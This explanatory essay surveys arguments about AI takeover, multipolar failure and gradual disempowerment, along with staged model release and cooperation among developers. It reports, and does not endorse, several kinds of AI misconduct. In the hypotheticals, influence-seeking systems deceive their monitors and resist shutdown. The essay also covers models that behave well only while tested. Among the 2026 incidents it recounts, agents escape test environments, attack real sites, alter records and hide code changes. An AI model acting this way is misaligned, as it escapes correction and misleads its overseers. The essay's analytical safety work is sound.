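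It matters a great deal who owns the services. If every service had its own developer, a leading project would have had to overtake thousands of specialists to dominate. With foundation models, it needs a large enough lead in one kind of system, because one advance can improve its translation, engineering and AI research services at once.

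## 2019–2021: from takeover by one system to failure among many

The catastrophe feared in the older case for a decisive project was a single AI that surprised its makers and overpowered everyone else. Christiano expected many groups to be using powerful AI before anyone built a superintelligence, which would make that catastrophe less likely. But *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described two ways humanity could still lose control of a world full of AI systems, without any one of them gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

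He assumed that developers had failed to make AI systems that try to do what people want, and that companies and governments were using the systems widely anyway. Wide use becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster, so he expected a fast enough takeoff to look more like the older picture. The basic problems would be much the same, but they would develop inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

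### Optimizing what is easy to measure

A machine learning system can learn by trial and error if people can quickly measure its success. It can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. It can't learn this way to help Bob decide whether Alice would make society better, because nobody can check the result soon enough. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to increase people's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

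Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expected AI to strengthen this tendency greatly. Suppose a police force rewards an AI system for reducing reported crimes. The system finds that better patrols cut reports by 5 percent and a more tedious complaints form cuts them by 20 percent, so it recommends the form. When officials notice, they add a survey of how safe people feel, and the system learns to hide bad news. Officials can keep correcting the measures until the system becomes too complicated for them. They then need AI to design the corrections, which means choosing another measure for that AI to pursue.

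Christiano expected the same pattern in business and politics. Companies would earn their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own more and more, while their advisers manipulated them into believing that they were using their wealth to change the world. People really would get richer for a while, and thoughtful people would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that it had. A country that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily.

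In the 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano explained why people could not simply undo this later. By then AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world and would not want people to reverse the change.

### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's other story concerns AI systems that want influence for their own purposes. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Once AI systems understand the world well enough, one that wants influence will also score well, because good scores earn it more responsibility. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while developers intend a much narrower range of goals. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. Still,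 he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

Such systems would be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, they reward the appearance of honesty. A monitor has to understand more than a deceptive system does to catch it. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the monitor must be an AI too, and it may also be deceptive.

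At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful. Now and then an automated company might run off with its customers' money, or a law enforcement system might defend itself when officials tried to switch it off. If people dealt well with these small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify an expensive response. Meanwhile, society would become more dependent on AI, until it could no longer recover if many systems failed together.

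Such a joint failure is much more likely if the systems share a reason to misbehave. Suppose a country relies on five automated services, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, all five will fail together about once in ten billion months. But if the services are influence-seeking systems, they behave well only while people can punish them. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could remove that restraint from all five at once. They could then fail together without planning to, and each failure would make the others worse.

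The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on *What failure looks like*, worried that readers were missing how violent the result could be. He expected any effective army to be robotic by then, so AI systems with the wrong goals would command military force that humanity could not overcome. This would still be a takeover, but systems from many developers could carry it out.

Neither story requires a project with a large lead. A hundred companies with equally good AI could bring about both, if they all relied on easily measured goals and similar training methods. Stopping the most reckless company would leave 99 others with the same problem.

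### Dangerous situations instead of dangerous developers

A month before Christiano's essay, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that policy analysts usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. They criticized this division because both categories direct attention to the last person or machine involved. They added a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's circumstances so that even careful and well-meaning people feel pressure to make dangerous choices.

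One of their examples was the European railway system before the First World War. Because train schedules interlocked, governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilize completely or not at all. Many historians think this helped turn a series of largely defensive decisions into a general war, although others dispute it. The railways worked as intended. AI could have a similar effect if it became so good at tracking missiles and submarines that a country doubted its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. That country might then escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting.

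Competition can also help cause what looks like a simple accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had disabled the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and the company's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

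Regulators can relieve this kind of pressure within a country by imposing the same rules on everyone, but no legitimate authority above countries can do this for them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Replacing one careless developer with a careful one would often leave the risk about the same.

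The AI researchers Critch and Krueger reached a similar view from the technical side in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They noted that most safety research dealt with one person instructing one AI system, and they expected that situation to end soon after anyone made it work. Outsiders would want a share of control over a powerful system, and other groups would imitate it. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, and could make money by selling copies. It would therefore be hard to keep a decisive project a single project with a single AI, even if its technology worked perfectly.

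They also described a dangerous AI that no one team had built. Suppose one group deploys a powerful system that manages machine learning projects online but lacks some important ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies the missing ability. The system learns about the algorithm, adopts it and becomes impossible to stop. Each group's decision might have been harmless by itself, and nobody was responsible for the combination. A project that wanted to prevent this would have to watch both groups and foresee how their work would interact, because looking for the most reckless developer would not be enough.

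Critch and Krueger left open whether people would manage to coordinate. They cited the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to ban CFC production, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. But they also cited the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading programs caused a sudden, severe fall in financial markets. Since either precedent might apply, they wanted researchers to study, before the world urgently needed the answer, how multiple people could safely delegate to multiple AI systems.

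### The production web

In March 2021, Critch turned this concern into a concrete story of human extinction. It is an example of multipolar failure, a catastrophe that comes from the interaction of many actors or AI systems, with no single one taking over. The central scenario of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is the "production web", which develops as follows:

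1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Several competing companies turn it into software that advises managers.
2. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle personal conflicts. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.
3. Largely automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
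4. One company in the web develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of the web's companies, who receive generous payments for leaving.
5. Banks run by people are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the financial records that would have shown them what the companies were doing.
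6. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. Nobody can prove in court that the companies are harming consumers, and even their own boards can't tell whether they are serving people or just keeping them content.
7. People finally agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the factories are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

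Each company's AI pursues something like maximum production in its industry, because the early developers tuned it for productive business practices. Fully automated companies then outcompete those that wait for human approval. Suppose each group starts with half of an industry's output, and the automated companies grow by 20 percent a year while the others grow by 10 percent. After 20 years, the companies with human approval produce only 15 percent of the output. This happens without any company attacking another or being far ahead of its nearest competitor.

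Critch varied the story to show how little the details matter. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and the rest have to follow or lose influence. By the time people want to shut the web down, doing so would mean a civil war. In a much faster version, automated trading organizations go from their first release to covering the Earth with factories in about two years.

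Critch called a process of this kind robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it tends to continue whoever carries out each step. For example, when a group is walking to a restaurant, one person may wander off and others may take the lead, but the group still arrives. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, said market structure and regulation explain such a process better than the choices of particular firms do. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats Critch's concept as essentially the same idea as the structural causes Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described.

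The story assumes that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method available. A reviewer who admired the essay objected that large organizations can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Both would make the web less certain to form, or at least slower to form. Inefficiency would help most in organizations with power, such as governments and armies.

### Would obedient AI be enough?

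In the discussion that followed, Christiano wondered why the companies' owners fared so badly. If each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, it would hardly let them run out of food and oxygen. He thought an AI that keeps its board satisfied from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants is plainly misaligned. If so, researchers could prevent the production web by solving alignment for individual systems.

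Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. Each board might let its AI give slightly less weight to human welfare because competitors were doing so, even though every board wished the others would stop. Many small losses can compound into a total one, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

They also disagreed about how much it would cost to look after people. Christiano thought it would cost so little that owners who cared about human welfare would lose ground very slowly. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people. If wealth grows in proportion to reinvestment, that owner's share of the economy falls by about a third while the whole economy grows 10,000-fold. Christiano's rough estimate was that it would fall by half. In the earlier example, requiring human approval cut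 a company's growth rate in half, and companies that required it soon became unimportant. Here, spending on people cuts the growth rate by only about a twenty-fifth. The production web is therefore much more plausible if human control slows growth substantially than if only spending on human welfare does. Critch also expected owners who cared about people to invest in the faster companies or copy them, which would strengthen the process they were trying to survive.

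Shulman expected governments to intervene. He reasoned that the few powers that dominate the AI industry already regulate companies and invade small countries over threats far less serious than one that could kill their own leaders. Honest AI advisers would warn these governments in time. Shulman thought aligning individual systems reasonably well would remove most of the risk, though the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous gambles.

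This is a strong reply to a story in which everyone can eventually see the danger, but a weaker one if the warnings come after the factories are too well defended to stop. Critch still put the chance of extinction through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures at 10 percent or more this century, compared with at most about 3 percent for a takeover by a single power.

### Institutions or a central authority?

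Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies would not be enough. If a regulator closed the first company in the production web, its competitors would take over its customers. Governments and companies would have to reduce the pressure to compete and find better ways to cooperate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise wanted shared norms and institutions, with technical ways to monitor the agreed limits and political ways to punish violations. If they are right, a single project can neither cause such a failure nor prevent it by being careful.

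But someone could draw the opposite conclusion from the same stories. If competition forces everyone to give up control, somebody must be able to restrain the competition. This was why Bostrom had found a singleton attractive. An ordinary careful developer would face the same competitive pressure as the developer it replaced, while a project that performed a pivotal act would be trying to remove that pressure.

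However, the authority need not belong to an AI project. The Montreal Protocol restrained every CFC producer without putting one of them in charge, and Shulman thought the leading powers were few enough to bargain with one another. An AI project would have to win the competition before it could impose order. In the production web, companies win by handing more and more decisions to AI, so the winner might have too little control over its own systems to use its victory well. These stories are therefore a better argument for authority over the competitors than for one of them winning.

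### Why a gradual takeoff might be worse

A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay argued that a slow takeoff was in some ways more dangerous than a fast one. After a fast takeoff, the first superintelligence has only human opponents. If it is aligned, it needs only enough power to stop people from building a misaligned one. In a slow takeoff, several superintelligences compete, and some of them are probably misaligned. An aligned AI must then compete successfully with unsafe systems already in use.

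MIRI's deliberately limited AGI would face the same difficulty. If safety precautions halved a superintelligence's effective capability, it could still easily overpower human opponents, but it would be at a two-to-one disadvantage against an equally advanced rival without precautions. The same precautions can therefore be a much greater handicap in a longer takeoff.

A pivotal act also becomes harder to plan. A reader of the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano pointed out that a project could no longer assume the world would look roughly the same when it was ready to act. For example, it might plan to disable its rivals' computers, then find that AI had made them secure. The reader also thought people might solve the problems of ordinary AI systems running out of control but later die from a self-improving AI they had no plan for.

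These are good reasons not to treat a slow takeoff as safe, but they don't show it is worse overall. As a reply to the 2018 comment put it, some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. A commenter on Critch's stories thought a slower takeoff would reduce both kinds of danger, but the danger from a single system much more. If it cut the risk of takeover by one system from 30 to 5 percent and the risk of multipolar failure from 15 to 10 percent, people would be considerably safer, and multipolar failure would become the main problem.

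### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) later moved the argument further from the older story. It argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden advance or a coordinated bid for power by AI systems, even if each system successfully pursued the goals its users had given it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. For over a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay for labour, and workers spend that money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Harmful ideologies tend to disappear when they ruin the communities that hold them. If AI can replace people in all these roles, these limits no longer apply. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*,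 a set of rough notes on the paper, praises the point about harmful ideologies in particular.

Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated its police and army would depend on its citizens even less. People might stay rich for some time while losing influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably.

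Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedies may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. The same dependence weakens the case for using a central authority to curb competition. A decisive project with its own AI workforce would need the public's cooperation even less than an ordinary government does, so whether it behaved well would depend almost entirely on its values.

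One country can't solve the problem alone either. If careful countries give up some of the economic benefits of AI, the strongest economies will belong to countries whose people have the least influence. The paper calls for international coordination but acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. It also quotes Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result.

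Some critics again appealed to honest advisers, arguing that people with aligned AI could ask it whether they were losing power and what to do about it. A defender of the paper asked who would do the asking, and suggested that the AI might advise reforming the entire government, which would be good advice but politically very hard to follow. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* criticizes alignment researchers for leaving the problem to future AI, or for treating it as another multipolar scenario or as Christiano's story about influence-seeking. Christiano had assumed that alignment fails, whereas the paper argues that successful alignment would not be enough.

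The lack of detail is a more serious weakness. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence like the comparison with oil states. Without them, it is hard to say how much influence humans would have to lose before the process became irreversible, or what would count as an early sign. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional, multi-agent risk with no single defining event, so there may be no one moment that prompts people to act.

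In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would offer so little resistance. The paper argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their work or status may organize against AI, and others may organize to defend it. Their beliefs can matter as much as what AI does, just as a rumour can bankrupt a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore expects that major social conflict could come before the most advanced AI exists, and that AI development could change direction, reverse or jump.

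Jedlička's argument makes a steady, unopposed decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Christiano had already imagined popular movements that aimed at the wrong targets and countries that slowed down and fell behind. Resistance should be most effective early, while companies and governments still need people's work, but people would have to recognize the problem in time. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2026, suggests that public understanding may already have declined too far for society to notice that its institutions are failing it and to coordinate a response.

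## 2018–2020: learning from weaker systems and cooperation among developers

The older case for a decisive project assumed that alignment must work on the first critical try. In a slow takeoff, ordinary developers can first deploy a series of weaker systems, whose failures are not fatal, and correct what goes wrong before stronger ones arrive. If this works, safety no longer depends on one exceptionally careful project.

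Learning from weaker systems works only if failures appear early, in systems too weak to do irreversible harm. Drexler was among those who expected small failures to come before large ones. People must also notice the failures, which is easier when a car crashes than when an adviser leaves out bad news. Finally, the failures must resemble those of stronger systems closely enough for the same remedies to help. For example, checking every answer by hand may keep a weak system honest, but it stops working once people can no longer judge the answers.

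Developers also need time to respond. Suppose a developer takes three months to notice a failure and six more to fix it. If a new generation of AI arrives every year, the next generation can benefit. If one arrives every four months, the fix for the first generation comes only in time for the fourth. A takeoff can therefore be smooth and still be too fast to learn from. Developers must also be willing to act on what they learn, even if a rival doesn't wait for them.

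### Rohin Shah's case for optimism

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave a roughly 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. The estimate assumed that the AI safety field vanished but its existing work and other conscientious AI researchers remained. He called the figure extremely rough and worried that it was overconfident. It left out other catastrophes he thought possible, such as AI systems gradually pushing people out of the economy without deceiving anyone. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, described the 90 percent as unusually large in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019).

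Shah's main reason was that gradual progress would let people correct AI systems along the way. He expected AI to fail in lesser ways before it could cause extinction, and he expected researchers to fix the causes instead of patching the symptoms and redeploying the system. He knew that others disagreed about how researchers would respond. His example was fairness, which researchers studied extensively once people noticed that AI systems could treat groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is good evidence that researchers respond to a known problem, but it doesn't show whether companies would hold back a profitable system until the problem was solved.

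He thought developers would be careful for selfish reasons too, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. In a nuclear standoff, each side gains something from being able to destroy the other, but a misaligned AI would also destroy whoever built it. This should restrain developers who believe in the danger, but not those who think their own system is safe.

Shah had two further reasons, which he considered weaker. He expected AI systems to use more human concepts, such as objects, causes and deception, as they became more powerful, which would make them easier for researchers to understand. Researchers might, for instance, find a part of a neural network that responds when one person in a conversation is deceiving another. He also doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and a general intelligence that serves it, as many arguments for AI risk assume.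 He said this doubt mostly lowered his confidence in those arguments and was not a positive reason to expect safety.

Shah's optimism depended most on gradual takeoff. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70 percent or more, though he found such a world hard to picture. These figures imply that he gave a sudden jump at most a one-in-seven chance, because anything higher would by itself bring the total risk above 10 percent. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, but his definition includes takeoffs much slower than a week, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. If jumps as sudden as Shah's did have a one-in-three chance, they would contribute 23 percentage points of risk, which is too much to support Shah's optimism.

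Shah also doubted that anyone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He would have been surprised if the first human-level AI gave its owner anything close to one, though he thought an AI a thousand times as capable might. He expected power to shift gradually between competitors, with no point at which one of them could say it had won. A developer that agreed with him would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

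Adam Gleave, a student at the same centre, was less reassuring three weeks later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he said that several unsolved technical problems could plausibly arise in AI systems without much warning. He also thought AI researchers paid too little attention to building safe and reliable systems.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI was already trying a modest version of this approach. When it announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest over the next nine months.

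| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | a first paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | a report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | an updated report |

The delay gave OpenAI and four outside groups time to study each version before the next came out. Kreps and McCain at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories the model had written. People found the best stories from the 355-million version credible about 66 percent of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75 percent of the time, similar to real *New York Times* articles. A second study used stories that nobody had selected by hand, and found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. OpenAI therefore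 had some reason to think that releasing the largest version would add relatively little to the danger of convincing fake news.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but no significant attempts at it. Governments and sophisticated criminals would have been much harder to observe, so this was better evidence about amateurs than about the most dangerous users.

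The work on detectors exposed a difficulty with learning from weaker systems. OpenAI's simple detector distinguished the smallest version's text from human writing with 88 percent accuracy, but only 74 percent for the largest version, when guessing would have scored 50 percent. A more advanced detector reached about 95 percent on the largest. Detectors trained on text from large versions worked well on small ones, but those trained on small versions did worse on large ones. Developers in a slow takeoff need what they learn from weak systems to apply to strong ones, which is the harder direction.

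The experiment dealt with people misusing a model, not with a model hiding plans of its own. It also depended on what other developers did. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model before OpenAI had finished its release, while a student in Munich who had intended to publish one changed his mind after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that OpenAI had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would build such systems, and they recommended better communication between organizations. Leaks can end a staged release even sooner. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service in 2022. Somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

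### The incentive to cut corners

A developer that waits while its rivals continue may lose customers without making the world much safer. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) worked out when AI companies would still choose to be careful. All three worked at OpenAI, and Askell and Brundage had also worked on the release of GPT-2.

They argued that competition could push companies to invest less in safety than they would like. Testing takes time and money, and the first company to market may gain customers, data and talented staff. If one company tests less and moves ahead, its rivals have a reason to test less too. The companies may all end up in the same positions as before, but with riskier products.

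Suppose two companies must each decide whether to be careful or cut corners. The letters are Askell and colleagues' labels for one company's payoffs, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | *a* = 10 | *b* = 2 |
| Company cuts corners | *c* = 12 | *d* = 4 |

Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. The company should be careful if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. With these numbers, being careful is worth 2 + 8*p* and cutting corners is worth 4 + 8*p*, so the company gains 2 by cutting corners whatever it expects its rival to do. The rival reasons in the same way, so both cut corners and each gets 4, when each could have had 10 if both had been careful.

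Askell and colleagues identified five changes that make care more attractive. Companies can trust each other more, which raises *p*. They can also gain more when everyone is careful (*a*), lose less when they are careful but a rival isn't (*b*), gain less from cutting corners while a rival is careful (*c*), or lose more when everyone cuts corners (*d*). Suppose customers would leave a company that cut corners against a careful rival, so that *c* falls from 12 to 8. Care is then the better choice if *p* is above one half. If the companies also share their safety research, a careful company loses less time, and *b* might rise from 2 to 3. Care is then the better choice if *p* is above one third. Together, these two changes allow companies to cooperate with much less trust, though they don't force anyone to be careful.

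Other industries already have such incentives. Drug companies also want to be first, but regulators, courts and customers punish unsafe products severely enough to stop most races to the bottom. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company can move to another country to avoid regulation. Industries can also regulate themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear operators have an organization that inspects their plants, and it is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's safety programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties.

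Repetition also helps. Suppose the two companies face the original payoffs repeatedly, and each stops cooperating for good if the other cheats. Cheating then gains a company 2 in the current round but loses it 6 in every later one. Being careful is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in four. A slow takeoff should offer many rounds, as companies release one generation of AI after another. But Askell and colleagues warned in a footnote that even continuous progress might be so rapid that development would be more like a single round. Courts and regulators might also respond too slowly. Cooperation therefore needs time for much the same reason that iterative learning does.

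A slow takeoff also makes cooperation harder in one respect. If it keeps several companies close together, they have more to gain from cutting corners, because a small increase in speed can change who is ahead. They also have little time to spare, whereas a project with a long lead can use some of that lead to work on safety, as MIRI's plan required. OpenAI had proposed a remedy in 2018. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This cooperation would have concentrated effort in a single leading project, much as advocates of a decisive project had recommended.

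Askell and colleagues presented this as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. They assumed that the first company would have at least a moderate advantage, although later entrants often do better in other industries. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this was true.

### Checking what rivals do

A threat to stop cooperating with cheats only works if developers can tell who has cheated. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) addressed this problem with verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence. One of its central questions was how a developer could verify that competitors were following good safety practices and not cutting corners to get ahead. It compared AI with aviation, where passengers trust laws, inspections and technical standards rather than a manufacturer's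 advertised commitment to safety.

Their ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware. Developers should work towards outside audits, pay people who find safety flaws, and organize "red teams" that look for ways a system could cause harm. Systems in critical uses should keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. At least one laboratory should measure in detail how much computing power a project uses, so that others can learn how to check such figures. Governments should give academic researchers enough computing power to test companies' claims.

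Brundage and colleagues also wanted developers to share information about incidents, which would make iterative learning much faster. If ten companies use similar training methods and keep their failures secret, each may have to suffer the same accident to learn about it. If they share what they find, all ten may learn from one accident. But a company that reports its failures looks less safe than a rival that hides them, so it needs some assurance that the others will report theirs.

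The report acknowledged that some important claims can't be verified and that governments still have to give developers good reasons to behave well. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a certain test much more easily than that a model has no dangerous goals. An agreement also protects people only from the developers that join it. These papers proposed rules and incentives to make fewer developers careless, rather than relying on one careful project to stop the careless ones, as the older case did. Neither approach works if a single capable developer stays outside it.

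### Systems that behave well until they are strong

Learning from weaker systems could fail even if every developer were careful. If an AI behaves well until its operators can't stop it, as Yudkowsky feared, developers won't see the most important kind of failure early on.

Shah thought that if a misaligned AI caused human extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first, because otherwise they would have switched it off. But he would have been very surprised if no earlier system had been caught trying to deceive people. A system may learn to mislead people before it learns to judge when this will work. If people had only a 1 percent chance of catching each attempt, they would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one in 300.

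The interviewers suggested that developers might mistake an attempted deception for an ordinary error. Shah admitted that he had no particular argument against this, but he thought that people who found a system withholding information would want to know why. His reply is a good reason to expect some warning, but it is less helpful about what happens after developers have corrected every deception they found. They may have removed the tendency to deceive, or only the cases they could catch. A later model that never seems to deceive anyone would fit both explanations.

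### The evidence of 2026

By 2026, AI systems were capable enough to cause real incidents, and many of these fitted Shah's expectations. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models attacked real targets on the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests had been set up incorrectly. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept working on their assigned exercises, did not coordinate with other copies, and never tried to conceal their actions. Some tried to stop the task.

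Anthropic learned from this much as optimists had hoped. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that watches for models probing or leaving a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic said that examples of agents altering records or hiding changes to code let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. It had also reported substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail. But progress is easier on a known test than on the general problem, because developers know which behaviour to correct.

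OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, is the clearest case of a developer acting on a warning before release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was more capable than earlier ones but did worse than its predecessor on two measures of alignment. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and that it expected them to be even more capable.

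This supports Shah, since deception appeared in a system far from able to take over the world and led the developer to give up a valuable product. But the new model was less honest than the one before it, so safety does not automatically carry over from one generation to the next. A developer may have to solve the same problem again whenever it changes how it trains its models.

These incidents also showed that caution has to begin before release. With GPT-2, OpenAI treated publication as the dangerous step. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported on September 1. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, and it now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use it. Releasing a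 model in stages cannot contain the first failure if the model can do damage during testing.

The evidence on cooperation is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. OpenAI thus accepted the risk, described by Askell and colleagues, of being careful while a rival does not slow down. This suggests that a company will accept the disadvantages of a short pause, but it is little evidence about a year-long one. In September, the heads of both companies joined others in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This call committed neither company to anything the other could check, so it was not a verifiable claim.

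Somebody noticed each of these failures, so they can't show how many others remain hidden. They also don't show whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. A model that wanted to look safe would behave better, but one that believed nothing was real might take less care. The tests in which Claude models attacked real websites described the setting as a simulation. However, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, so a mistaken belief about the setting was not the whole explanation.

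If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, passing the test is much weaker evidence that the model is trustworthy. Suppose a trustworthy model passes 95 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one that can't recognize tests passes 50 percent of the time. A pass then nearly doubles the odds that the model is trustworthy. If the untrustworthy model recognizes 80 percent of tests and passes all of those, it passes 90 percent of the time overall, and a pass raises the odds by only about 6 percent. A failure is still informative, because a model faking good behavior would have avoided it. OpenAI therefore had good grounds for rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra, but a developer whose model passes the same tests has weaker grounds for trusting it.

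## 2019–2021: whether a gradual takeoff can still give one project a decisive lead

Slow takeoff weakened the case for a decisive project largely by making an overwhelming lead look too hard to get. In 2018, Christiano wrote that getting 12 months ahead in a fast-moving world would be about as hard as developing airplanes 30 years early. In August 2019, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of the future but argued that there was still at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to take over the world.

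He did not expect a human group to use that ability for conquest, but a misaligned AI inside the leading project might. A project with an aligned AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects, which would be a pivotal act even in a slow takeoff.

### From thirty years to four months

Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo therefore asked how large a lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. He expressed the gaps in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a side that is 400 points stronger wins about 90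 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world had been around 1910.

If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years (less than four months) to 3 years should be enough during takeoff.

Kokotajlo admitted that he was no historian, and the thought experiment overstates the later army's advantage. German tanks in the world of 1910 would soon have needed fuel, ammunition and spare parts that no other country could supply in quantity. But the argument requires only the weaker claim that a technological lead of a given length became more valuable as progress sped up.

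He also answered a common objection, that to get so far ahead one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his simple model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. A project can use its own secrets and everything that anyone has published. Suppose there are 100 published ideas, the leader has 20 secret ones, and ten rivals each have 10 secrets, all different. The rivals know 200 ideas between them, but each can use only 110, while the leader can use 120. If projects with more ideas also discover new ones faster, the leader's advantage grows.

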